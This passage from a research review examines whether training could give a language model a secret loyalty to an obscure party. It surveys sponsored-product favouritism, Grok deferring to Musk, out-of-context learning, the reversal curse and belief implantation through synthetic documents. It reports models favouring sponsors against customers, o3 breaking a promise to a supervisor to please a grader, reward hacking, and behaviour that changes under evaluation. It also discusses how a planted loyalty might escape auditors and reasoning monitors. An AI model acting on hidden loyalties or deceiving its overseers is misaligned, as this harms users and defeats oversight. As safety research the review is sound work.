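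Obedience is a weaker explanation for what happened when Wu and colleagues gave firmer instructions. Most models shifted in the direction they were told to. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5, with extended thinking off, recommended it much less often than before when told to act only for the company. Calling the GPT models' behaviour loyalty would also be a stretch, because they had recommended the sponsored flight less often before the prompt mentioned whose interests came first.

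A loyal employee would also care how much the company stood to earn. To test this, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, then fitted the model's choices to

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s)

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient α is a fixed pull toward the sponsor, β is the weight on the burden to the customer, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. Most models' recommendations depended on the customer's wealth. Their response to the commission was much less consistent, and for several of them γ was zero or negative. Some models recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise that rate, but on the whole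 the models seem to have reacted more to the label "sponsored" than to the commission. That fits a stock promoter much better than an agent that wants its employer to prosper.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten newer models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. They found the same basic effect, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Their first attempt gave a sponsored rate of 4.7% because the automated judge ran out of space to write its verdicts, so small choices in the set-up can change these figures a lot.

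They also found that when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations from the ten newer models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A human salesman who badly wanted the sponsor to win could still have chosen columns that flattered it. The models apparently didn't, or not effectively, which suggests that the prompt had changed how they made recommendations without giving them much of a goal. The exception was a test in which the assistant was instructed to promote payday lenders and the user described money troubles. The ten newer models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200, but they had been told to do so, so obedience is again the simplest explanation.

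Borrowed loyalties like this can affect what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot got people to pick e-books that had been randomly assigned sponsorship much more often than ordinary search placement did. These experiments don't show whether commercial assistants work this way. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft state that sponsored content should stay separate from the assistant's answers and not influence them.

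### Changing only the name

Every prompt so far asked for a favour to the employer, or at least for a result the employer wanted. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, instead gave models two names and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to write one of the names beside each word. A model that puts "OpenAI" beside "wonderful" and "Google" beside "terrible" is scored as preferring OpenAI.

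When the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, without the system prompt that identifies it, it showed no preference between GPT and its rivals. With one line added, GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 97.9% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10.0% when told it was Google's model. Under the same treatment, the share of words on which Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google over OpenAI fell from 85.2% to 44.0%.

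The researchers then told the models that they were Kingo, an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI. The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI, though nobody had asked them to be loyal. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the case of the pipefitters' union. Seeing the name alone doesn't explain the effect, because the line "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce it. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased weakened the preference only slightly.

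Preferences between chief executives were harder to shift than preferences between companies. Gemini favored Sundar Pichai of Google over Sam Altman of OpenAI on 96.3% of the words when told its true identity, and on 94.9% when told it was ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues think this reflects how well known Pichai is. If they are right, a loyal character might be easier to attach to an obscure name than to a famous one, at least in a prompt, because an obscure name has no established reputation.

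Pairing words with names is very different from serving a company. Lehr and colleagues then tested advice about job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, and the models gave better ratings to whatever was aligned with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, typically by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The candidate had praised the model or the product ran on it, so the maker's interests were involved only indirectly.

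*The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with coding agents that bear more directly on the maker's commercial interests. The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex on programming tasks that required calling some company's AI model. When free to choose, Claude picked Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always picked OpenAI's. When the prompt described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still picked Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

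This loyalty was weaker outside the product. When accessed directly, without Claude Code's surrounding instructions, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's kit in 22% of runs, and in 16% when told that the rival's was better. Those instructions included a description of when to use a tool for Anthropic's kit. In its reasoning, Claude treated this description as a reason to prefer Anthropic, although it wasn't an instruction to do so. The write-up gives no comparable check for Codex. The favouritism was also not general, since neither agent gave code higher marks merely because it was labelled as the work of its own maker's model.

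The favouritism in both GPT-4o and Claude depended on the prompt, so neither result shows that training could build favouritism towards a stranger into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok 4 is the best-known case of a deployed model deferring to a principal the user hadn't mentioned. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. As far as Willison could establish, its system prompt contained no instruction to do this.

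xAI explained that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. As a fix, xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis that didn't rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

According to xAI, the model had inferred something like an employee's role from knowing who made it. Lehr and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because they show models siding with a maker on the basis of one line about their identity. A simpler reading is that Grok was looking for its own opinion and used its owner's as the closest substitute. Willison noticed that asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, could produce a very different response. This is slight evidence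 for the simpler reading, because an employee eager to please the boss would have reason to check the boss's views under either wording.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* offers a third possibility, that something in training made agreement with the chief executive a good proxy for whatever earned reward. The tendency would then be in the weights. xAI's fix doesn't show which explanation is right, because a new instruction can suppress a trained tendency just as well as it can correct an inference the model makes while answering.

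Later reports concern flattery more than deference. In November 2025 users posted answers in which Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions written to provoke such answers. People mocked Musk over the answers for several days, so an agent acting in his interests would probably have praised him less.

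Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much of a product's behaviour comes from the model. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports on a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, in which Grok recommended the Republican candidate in 92% of nearly 500 races. This result concerns loyalty to a party, not to Musk himself. When the researchers cut off Grok's access to the web, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. They also found that some queries had carried extra instructions that the user could not see. Grok's lean towards Republicans therefore seems to have depended heavily on what it read at the time.

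The Grok case is a very poor guide to how a model would treat an unknown principal, since Musk is about as well known as a principal can be. A better test would tell the same model that it was made by an invented company with an invented owner, put a few of the owner's opinions where a search could find them, and see whether the model searched for them. The schemer essay also points out that loyalty to someone prominent in the training data is less incriminating, because it could have arisen by accident. If Grok had been checking the views of a junior engineer at xAI, general knowledge about who owns the company would not have explained it.

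## Experiments that tie a behaviour to an unknown name through training text

One line in a prompt made models side with the invented company Ramp AI. Someone planting a secret loyalty can't rely on such a line, because the business that deploys the assistant can read its own prompt. They have to use training to link the name to the behaviour. Researchers first tried this with invented chatbots that had harmless quirks.

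### Seven chatbots known only by description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model that had read about a safety test during training could later use that knowledge to pass it. As a harmless substitute for such a test, they invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of what each one does. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text included no examples of the chatbots' answers.

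In the one-step test, the prompt contains a question in English and a request for Pangolin's reply. The prompt doesn't mention German, so the model has to recall the description and follow it. The researchers read samples of the replies to check whether the models first wrote out the description as a reminder, and found no cases of this.

Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest version of GPT-3 on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated many times, and it did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before this training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had another model reword each description in many ways, and accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when the training text also included examples of three other invented chatbots doing the tasks described for them. Those examples didn't help without the rewordings.

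The paper does not establish why rewording matters. One plausible reason is that a model can predict a repeated sentence by memorising its words, but when the wording varies, only the connection between Pangolin and German stays the same. Whatever the reason, ordinary text about an obscure firm may not be enough for a model to act on, since most facts appear only once on a two-page website.

Accuracy also rose with size across four GPT-3 models, which scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% from smallest to largest. Part of this increase comes from skill at the tasks themselves, because smaller models also did worse when the prompt stated the task. But the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions about as well as the largest. They could state what Pangolin does but usually didn't do it, which is a very simple case of Kwon's distinction between knowing how to be loyal and being loyal.

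The averages conceal large differences between the seven tasks:

| Described behaviour | Largest GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a fixed sentence about being helpful | 100% | 98% | 76% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% | 51% |
| Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 0% | 2% |
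| Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The most successful behaviour was the fixed sentence, which is close to an ordinary backdoor. Some of the other successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a country's name already suggests a calling code to a model that has just read about Aardvark, whichever chatbot the prompt mentions. Wording also had a large effect, with the largest model's average ranging from 5% to 42% across seven phrasings of the prompt.

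In the two-step test, the prompt identified the assistant only by its maker. Some training texts said that an invented company, Latent AI, makes Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both the company and the language. The prompt then asked how Latent's assistant would reply. LLaMA-13B had the best average, 9%. Nearly all of the successes were answers in German. GPT-3 models gave these on most inputs under one phrasing of the prompt, although the largest had never answered in German in the one-step results above. Berglund and colleagues argue that the models can't have done this without combining the two kinds of document. That seems right, but the ability is fragile, since it appeared under one phrasing and vanished under others.

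### A name as a variable

Two groups of researchers tested whether training can make a meaningless name work like a variable in a computer program, where someone can write x = 7 and then use x in place of 7.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) used random strings as aliases for famous people. One training document might say that "xyz" means Cleopatra, while others contain questions and answers about xyz. A model that connects them can answer a new question, such as what xyz did for a living, with "queen". Models answered such questions better when they had seen a correct definition of the string than when they had seen none.

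The definitions came from two sources, each marked by its own meaningless tag. One source's definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other's never did. The main result is that when the researchers later trained the model on new definitions alone, it absorbed more from the source that had been reliable. A model might therefore absorb a claim about an unknown firm more readily if the claim seems to come from a reliable source. However, on one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen before did better than those from the reliable source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

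A model can also work out what a name stands for when no document defines it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on distances between places with code names, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document revealed that City 50337 was Paris. When asked to name the city, the models were right 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. They also put 57% probability on the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. As a control, the researchers asked about the other code names, and the models gave the same answers much less often. Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them essentially failed, so the trained models probably identified the cities during training rather than while answering.

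Both experiments gave a new label to something famous. Once a model has connected xyz with Cleopatra or City 50337 with Paris, it can use everything it already knows about them under the new name. This can't happen with the pipefitters' union, because the model learned nothing about that union in pretraining. At best, a model could connect the name with trade unions in general, which would produce loyalty only to unions as a category.

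Some of the other tasks in *Connecting the Dots* come closer to giving a name new content. The researchers invented names for arithmetic functions and trained models only on inputs and outputs. The models could then often write out the function, including uncommon ones such as x + 883. In another task, models learned how biased a named coin was from individual flips. In 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities the model assigned were enough to tell a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance. It takes more than a hundred flips to tell two such coins apart reliably.

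So a model can link a name to a value that no document stated, at least if the value is a number or a short formula. An organisation's wishes take far longer to describe, and the models beat the baseline by only about 6% when they had to combine just two learned functions. When Treutlein and colleagues left out the names, models still learned something about the hidden functions, but they did badly in absolute terms. The researchers suggest that a name may help by giving the model somewhere to store what it has learned. This resembles the slot in the open-slot hypothesis, but the slot here belongs to a function or a city, and nobody has shown that a loyal character has one.

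### From a behaviour back to a name

Kwon doubted that a model trained to help the Chinese Communist Party in one kind of conversation would infer that it serves the party. That inference goes from a behaviour to a name, the reverse of the Pangolin test. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots Pangolin, Albatross (which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which prefers words beginning with vowels). Then they placed sample replies in the conversation as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

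After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The next most common choice, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. Versions that hadn't read the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, so the training text was responsible. But GPT-4o had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so it was biased towards that name from the start. It failed to make the inference for the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed for all three. Only one of the six combinations of model and chatbot succeeded, which gives Kwon's doubt a fair amount of support.

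These failures fit an older finding. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". A model trained with the name first couldn't produce the name when asked who composed the piece. The largest model got these facts right 50% of the time in the order it had seen and 0% in reverse. For facts that gave the description first, it scored 96.7% in the order it had seen and 0.1% in reverse. When asked for a name it had seen first in training, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the same training text. Rewording the facts, which had made the Pangolin test succeed, didn't help, and neither did showing other facts in both orders. Models can easily reverse a fact if it is in the prompt.

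The same asymmetry appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given only her name. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to disclose little about private individuals, which could explain some of the gap, but Llama models without any assistant training showed the same asymmetry.

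Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a good example of an obscure person in training text, because documents lead to her from someone famous and seldom start with her. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because a few things come up constantly and most come up rarely. The Communist Party appears in every position in a sentence, while a small firm might appear only at the end of sentences about its better-known customers.

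The order in which training text names the two parties determines what can trigger a planted loyalty. Suppose the text always names an assistant called Heron before the pipefitters' union it serves. Mentioning Heron might then lead the model to recall the union, but an email about the union might not lead it to recall Heron or any duty to serve. If the text always names the union first, the email might trigger the loyalty, while a question about whom Heron serves might get no useful answer. A model could therefore act for the pipefitters whenever they come up, yet be unable to name them when an auditor asks whom it serves. This argument extrapolates from facts to loyalties, and it may not hold for behaviour that a model has practised. Imran and colleagues cite research in which models could describe behaviour they had been trained to show, though no training text had described it.

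*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) finds that the curse also depends heavily on the training objective. GLM, which learns partly by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues encountered the curse with their aliases, as definitions that put the famous person before the random string taught the models very little about the string.

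### What a description does to later training

The commenter who disagreed with Kwon expected that a fairly small amount of further training could tie an existing character to a new cue. Two of the chatbot experiments are relevant here because the researchers then trained the behaviour directly, and could compare models already trained on a description with models that weren't.

Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small LLaMA model for writing cheerful film reviews as Pangolin, and gave it a much larger reward for writing in German. Nothing in the prompt hinted at this. Models trained on text saying that Pangolin speaks German soon used German in 88% of their replies, while control models, trained on the same text without Pangolin's descriptions, never discovered the larger reward.

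Barracuda, a chatbot described as French-speaking, and Narwhal, described here as Spanish-speaking, also began using some German, but at less than about a tenth of Pangolin's rate. Names that the model had met only in this training text were therefore enough to keep the behaviour mostly limited to Pangolin. But the chatbots had conflicting descriptions, which probably made them easier to tell apart than two trade unions in the same city would be.

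Imran and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked up a behaviour faster if it had first been trained on text about Axolotl. They taught the behaviour in rounds, using replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, the model trained on the Axolotl text used as many such words as a model without that training did after seven. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this declined in later rounds while its use of words beginning with vowels kept increasing. By the sixth round it used the name less often than before the first round. GPT-4o mini showed no clear speed-up.

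This partly supports the commenter, since descriptions of a character do seem to make the behaviour easier to train. But the name became less closely connected with the behaviour as training continued, and Imran and colleagues consider ordinary forgetting a possible cause. If the same happened with a loyalty, the model's habit of favouring someone might persist but lose its link to the intended name. Other researchers trace some results of this general kind to a single direction that training adds to a model's internal activity.

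### When both facts are new

To serve a principal without being told how, a model has to combine at least two facts, whom it serves and what that party wants. It already knows the second if the principal is famous, but both facts are new to it in the case of the pipefitters.

That difference matters a lot when the model can't write out its reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts in separate documents. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact, and if they could reason step by step in writing, they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included worked examples of such questions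 about other couples.

The result changed when the second fact was an old one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala and asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts of this kind, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly without written reasoning. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, so if recall were the only obstacle, a rough estimate of its score would be

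0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%

The gap between 64% and 20% is approximately what combining the facts costs, even in the favourable case.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the linking name causes the failure. A model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires Hay as a starting point, and the internal trace of a name about to be produced may not work as one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined this in a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact singly and practised combining some of them. It then handled new combinations if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, even when the first fact had never been part of any combination. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model stayed near chance however long it was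 trained.

Zhang and colleagues swapped internal traces between questions and confirmed that the model had identified the linking entity correctly. It failed afterwards because its upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, but not to look up anything new about that entity.

If large models work the same way, an unknown principal is at a disadvantage. Pretraining text often uses the Communist Party's aims as a second step in reasoning, for example to explain why an official did something. A model newly taught that it serves the party can draw on that practice. A model taught that it serves the pipefitters' union, and what the union wants, may still fail to combine the two facts. The disadvantage is smaller if the facts appear together. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both were in the same training document or in the prompt, but a document that states both whom the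 model serves and what that principal wants is presumably easier for a defender to spot.

Newer models are considerably better at combining facts they already know when they can't write out their reasoning. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its newer successor, Opus 4.5, so the improvement isn't consistent. All the questions use familiar facts, so the results don't show whether the same models could combine two facts about a company or person they had never read about before.

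Research on new architectures has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the failure by running the same layers twice, so that the second pass could build on the result of the first. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a looped model of this kind answered almost no two-step questions when the linking entity had been missing from every two-step training example. Their own design answered nearly all such questions when they trained it on the answers alone. When they trained it to predict every word, the way developers train language models, its accuracy rose and later fell.

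Even when the facts are in the prompt, a modest-sized model can fail to combine them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models a few sentences saying that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, then had them complete a sentence giving Bob's year of birth. With three years to choose from, no model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably did better than guessing, although the largest standard ones reached about 50% accuracy when the prompt contained no other text. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

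Many current assistants reason in writing before they act, which avoids most of these problems. A model could write that it serves the pipefitters, recall that they want the shipyard contract, and choose accordingly. But a monitor reading that reasoning could see the loyalty, which is a drawback if the loyalty is meant to be secret.

### The agent's name and the master's name

Pangolin is the name of the agent that acts, whereas the important name in a loyalty is that of whoever the agent's actions are supposed to benefit. The Latent AI test does link an unknown company's name to a behaviour, but the behaviour is answering in German, which does nothing for Latent AI. The company's name was an indirect way of referring to Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues gave each chatbot two such labels, and Pangolin's other one, the assistant with a 64k context window (the amount of text it can take in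 at once), served the same purpose without naming anything an agent could be loyal to.

The behaviours differ as well. Pangolin's description states what to do, and what to do is the same in every conversation. A retainer's description states only whom to please. In a situation s, a perfectly loyal retainer of principal N would pick

a* = argmax over a of V_N(a, s)

where a is a possible action and V_N(a, s) is how good that action would be by N's lights. Pretraining can't supply V_N for a union that doesn't exist, and the chatbot experiments never needed anything like it. Their descriptions relied on skills such as speaking German that the models already had, and Berglund and colleagues themselves say that a task absent from pretraining would be a harder test.

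A promoter's behaviour is much more like Pangolin's, because "recommends Latent AI's products" is nearly as fixed an instruction as "answers in German". The one-step results therefore make it fairly credible that training text could attach a promoter to an unknown company, although the test included no promoters. For a retainer, the results support only the first part of the job, recalling that a name goes with a role. Documents that state an invented party's preferences could supply more of V_N, but the model would still have to combine those preferences with the fact that it serves the party.

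The prompts also asked for Pangolin's reply, so the model never had to work out that it should play Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the importance of that step with a Brad Pitt who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication and does nothing, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. A deployed assistant could likewise have learned everything about Heron's devotion to the pipefitters and still treat it as a fact about some other machine. Its system prompt will probably say that it works for a firm selling boiler parts, and nobody using it will call it Heron. In Imran and colleagues' work, GPT-4o did take on a name from its own apparent behaviour, but only when the behaviour was as unmistakable as replying in German, and quietly favouring a union would be a far weaker clue.

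## Experiments that teach a model the wishes of an invented party

Even if a deployed model accepts that it is Heron and that Heron serves the pipefitters' union, it needs information about what the union wants. Someone could supply this in advance by training the model on synthetic documents, which are machine-written news articles, memos and textbook pages that present a chosen claim as true. Models trained on such documents often go on to treat the claim as fact.

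### Learning what a scorer likes

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and others, 2025) taught a language model the wishes of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the experiment gave the language model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it then acted on those beliefs.

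Højmark and colleagues chose four parties: the automated grader that scores a model's code, the people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, in the form of an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act". Their synthetic documents gave each party a preference on a small point of programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop over several lines or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Neither is more correct, so a model has little reason to favor one except to satisfy someone's preference.

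The documents described only what the parties wanted, not how AI models behave, so the results can't have come from a model following a description of itself. That explanation does apply to some similar results. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about its own habits, including that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then did so, but it may have been following the description.

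To check their method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please one party each: the grader, the users or the leadership. They then made two copies of each version and taught them opposite wishes. In one copy the favoured party N wanted comprehensions and a competing party D wanted loops, and in the other copy it was the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

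gap = R(N wants comprehensions, D wants loops) − R(N wants loops, D wants comprehensions)

A model that uses comprehensions regardless of what N wants scores 0, and one that always does what N wants scores 1. On short Python tasks, all three versions favoured their own party, and the version trained to please the grader favoured it over the users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well of the three.

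These results are good evidence that a model can have a *de dicto* disposition. The models first learned whom to please and later learned what that party wanted, and their behaviour reversed when the researchers reversed the wish. The results also make the failures to combine two new facts look less serious, at least for models that reason in writing, as these did.

However, the experiment supplied a party's wishes, not its name. Højmark and colleagues chose the grader, the user and the developer partly because any capable model already has strong reasons to represent them. They included the invented law as a control that a coding model would have little reason to care about, and trained no version of the model to satisfy it. A much closer test would be to train a model to please the pipefitters and only later teach it what they want.

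### Serving a scorer and serving a principal

A model can also learn to please the grader without anyone intending to teach it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to get high scores by cheating on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues taught this model wishes about comprehensions and found an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, similar training in cheating raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

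They found a similar trend in early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader wanted finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%.

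In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership would count any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. It had learned what both parties wanted but acted for only one. A model could likewise know all the pipefitters' wishes and do nothing about them, as Kwon's argument would suggest.

Pleasing a scorer resembles serving a principal because in both cases the model must find out what a particular party wants and apply it to new tasks. But o3 had been through long training that rewarded it for satisfying a grader, and models have no such history with a trade union. A scorer's preferences are also much simpler than a principal's interests. A model can satisfy a preference for comprehensions within a single answer, without planning ahead, keeping a secret or working out what a rival might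 do. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the promoter can be attached to a named party than that the retainer can.

### How deeply models believe what they learn

A model might repeat a claim from its training documents without relying on it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes:

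| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
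| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They called a belief deep if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. To test whether a model used a belief in related tasks, they taught it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that learned claims from synthetic documents generally used them in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false. Putting the claim in a persuasive prompt worked about as well.

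The researchers challenged the false claims by telling models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Document training was again less effective for egregious claims. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

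For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true claims and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell false statements from true ones. The probes flagged most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a flagged claim, since the probe may be detecting some other trace of the training.

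Ordinary claims about an invented firm most resemble the after-cutoff class, because no training text contradicts them. An example is a set of documents describing a six-person company that sells boiler parts and wants to open a second shop. This suggests that a model could come to believe such claims quite deeply, and that the firm's obscurity would help. A claim that the same company supplies half the boilers in Europe would be more like an egregious one.

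One reason for caution is that the model treated many of the after-cutoff claims as plausible before this training, so the training accounts for only part of their success. Another is that the claims concerned famous subjects. A model can connect a new fact about Indonesia with much that it learned earlier, but for an unknown firm, the documents have to supply most of those connections as well as the facts.

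An odd wish is harder to classify. A firm that wants fewer customers contradicts no scientific fact, but it goes against what nearly every text about business implies. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well how deeply it would believe the claim afterwards. If the same is true of wishes, a model will learn ordinary ones easily but have trouble learning unusual ones, which are the ones it couldn't have guessed. But the researchers tested claims about the world, and they say they left out beliefs about values.

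They also found that replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones made almost no difference, which is encouraging for anyone trying to teach a model about an obscure party. This fits poorly with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable, though apparent prestige is not the same as a record of accuracy.

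### Whether the firm seems real

Claude recognised the pipefitters' union as fictional, which raised the possibility that a model would treat loyalty to it as a game. Training documents might remove that obstacle. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured a model's sense of reality by asking whether various things were real or fictional and recording the probability p it gave to "real". They then calculated

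separation = (average p for 24 real things) − (average p for 24 fictional things)

The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and ones the researchers made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. A model that always tells real things from fictional ones scores 1. Training on documents about a single false claim lowered this score considerably but barely changed scores on general ability tests. A model that has read hundreds of articles about an invented union may therefore accept the union as real, but also become more credulous about other invented things.

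Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to produce one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. That part is a kind of open slot, though it holds a factual claim rather than the name of a company or person to be loyal to. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many different claims, with each document's claim in the slot, and then inserted claims the model had never seen. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

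Training can teach a small model to accept new contents in a slot, and having seen varied contents there before seems to help a lot. If loyal characters work similarly, a model that has seen thousands of servants with different masters should accept a new master fairly easily. This is only an analogy, and believing a statement requires much less than serving someone. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and the trained model gave them up under pushback more readily than models trained on documents about one claim.

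Claims about events after the cutoff did worst here, the opposite of what Slocum and colleagues found for claims learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knew nothing about these events, so it attributed the claims to the prompt. A model can absorb a claim about Roman concrete into what it already knows about the subject, but it could only have learned about an unknown firm's plans from the prompt. An unknown firm may therefore be easy to teach a model about through training documents but difficult through prompts, at least if the model is supposed to treat the information as its own knowledge.

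### Knowing a wish without using it

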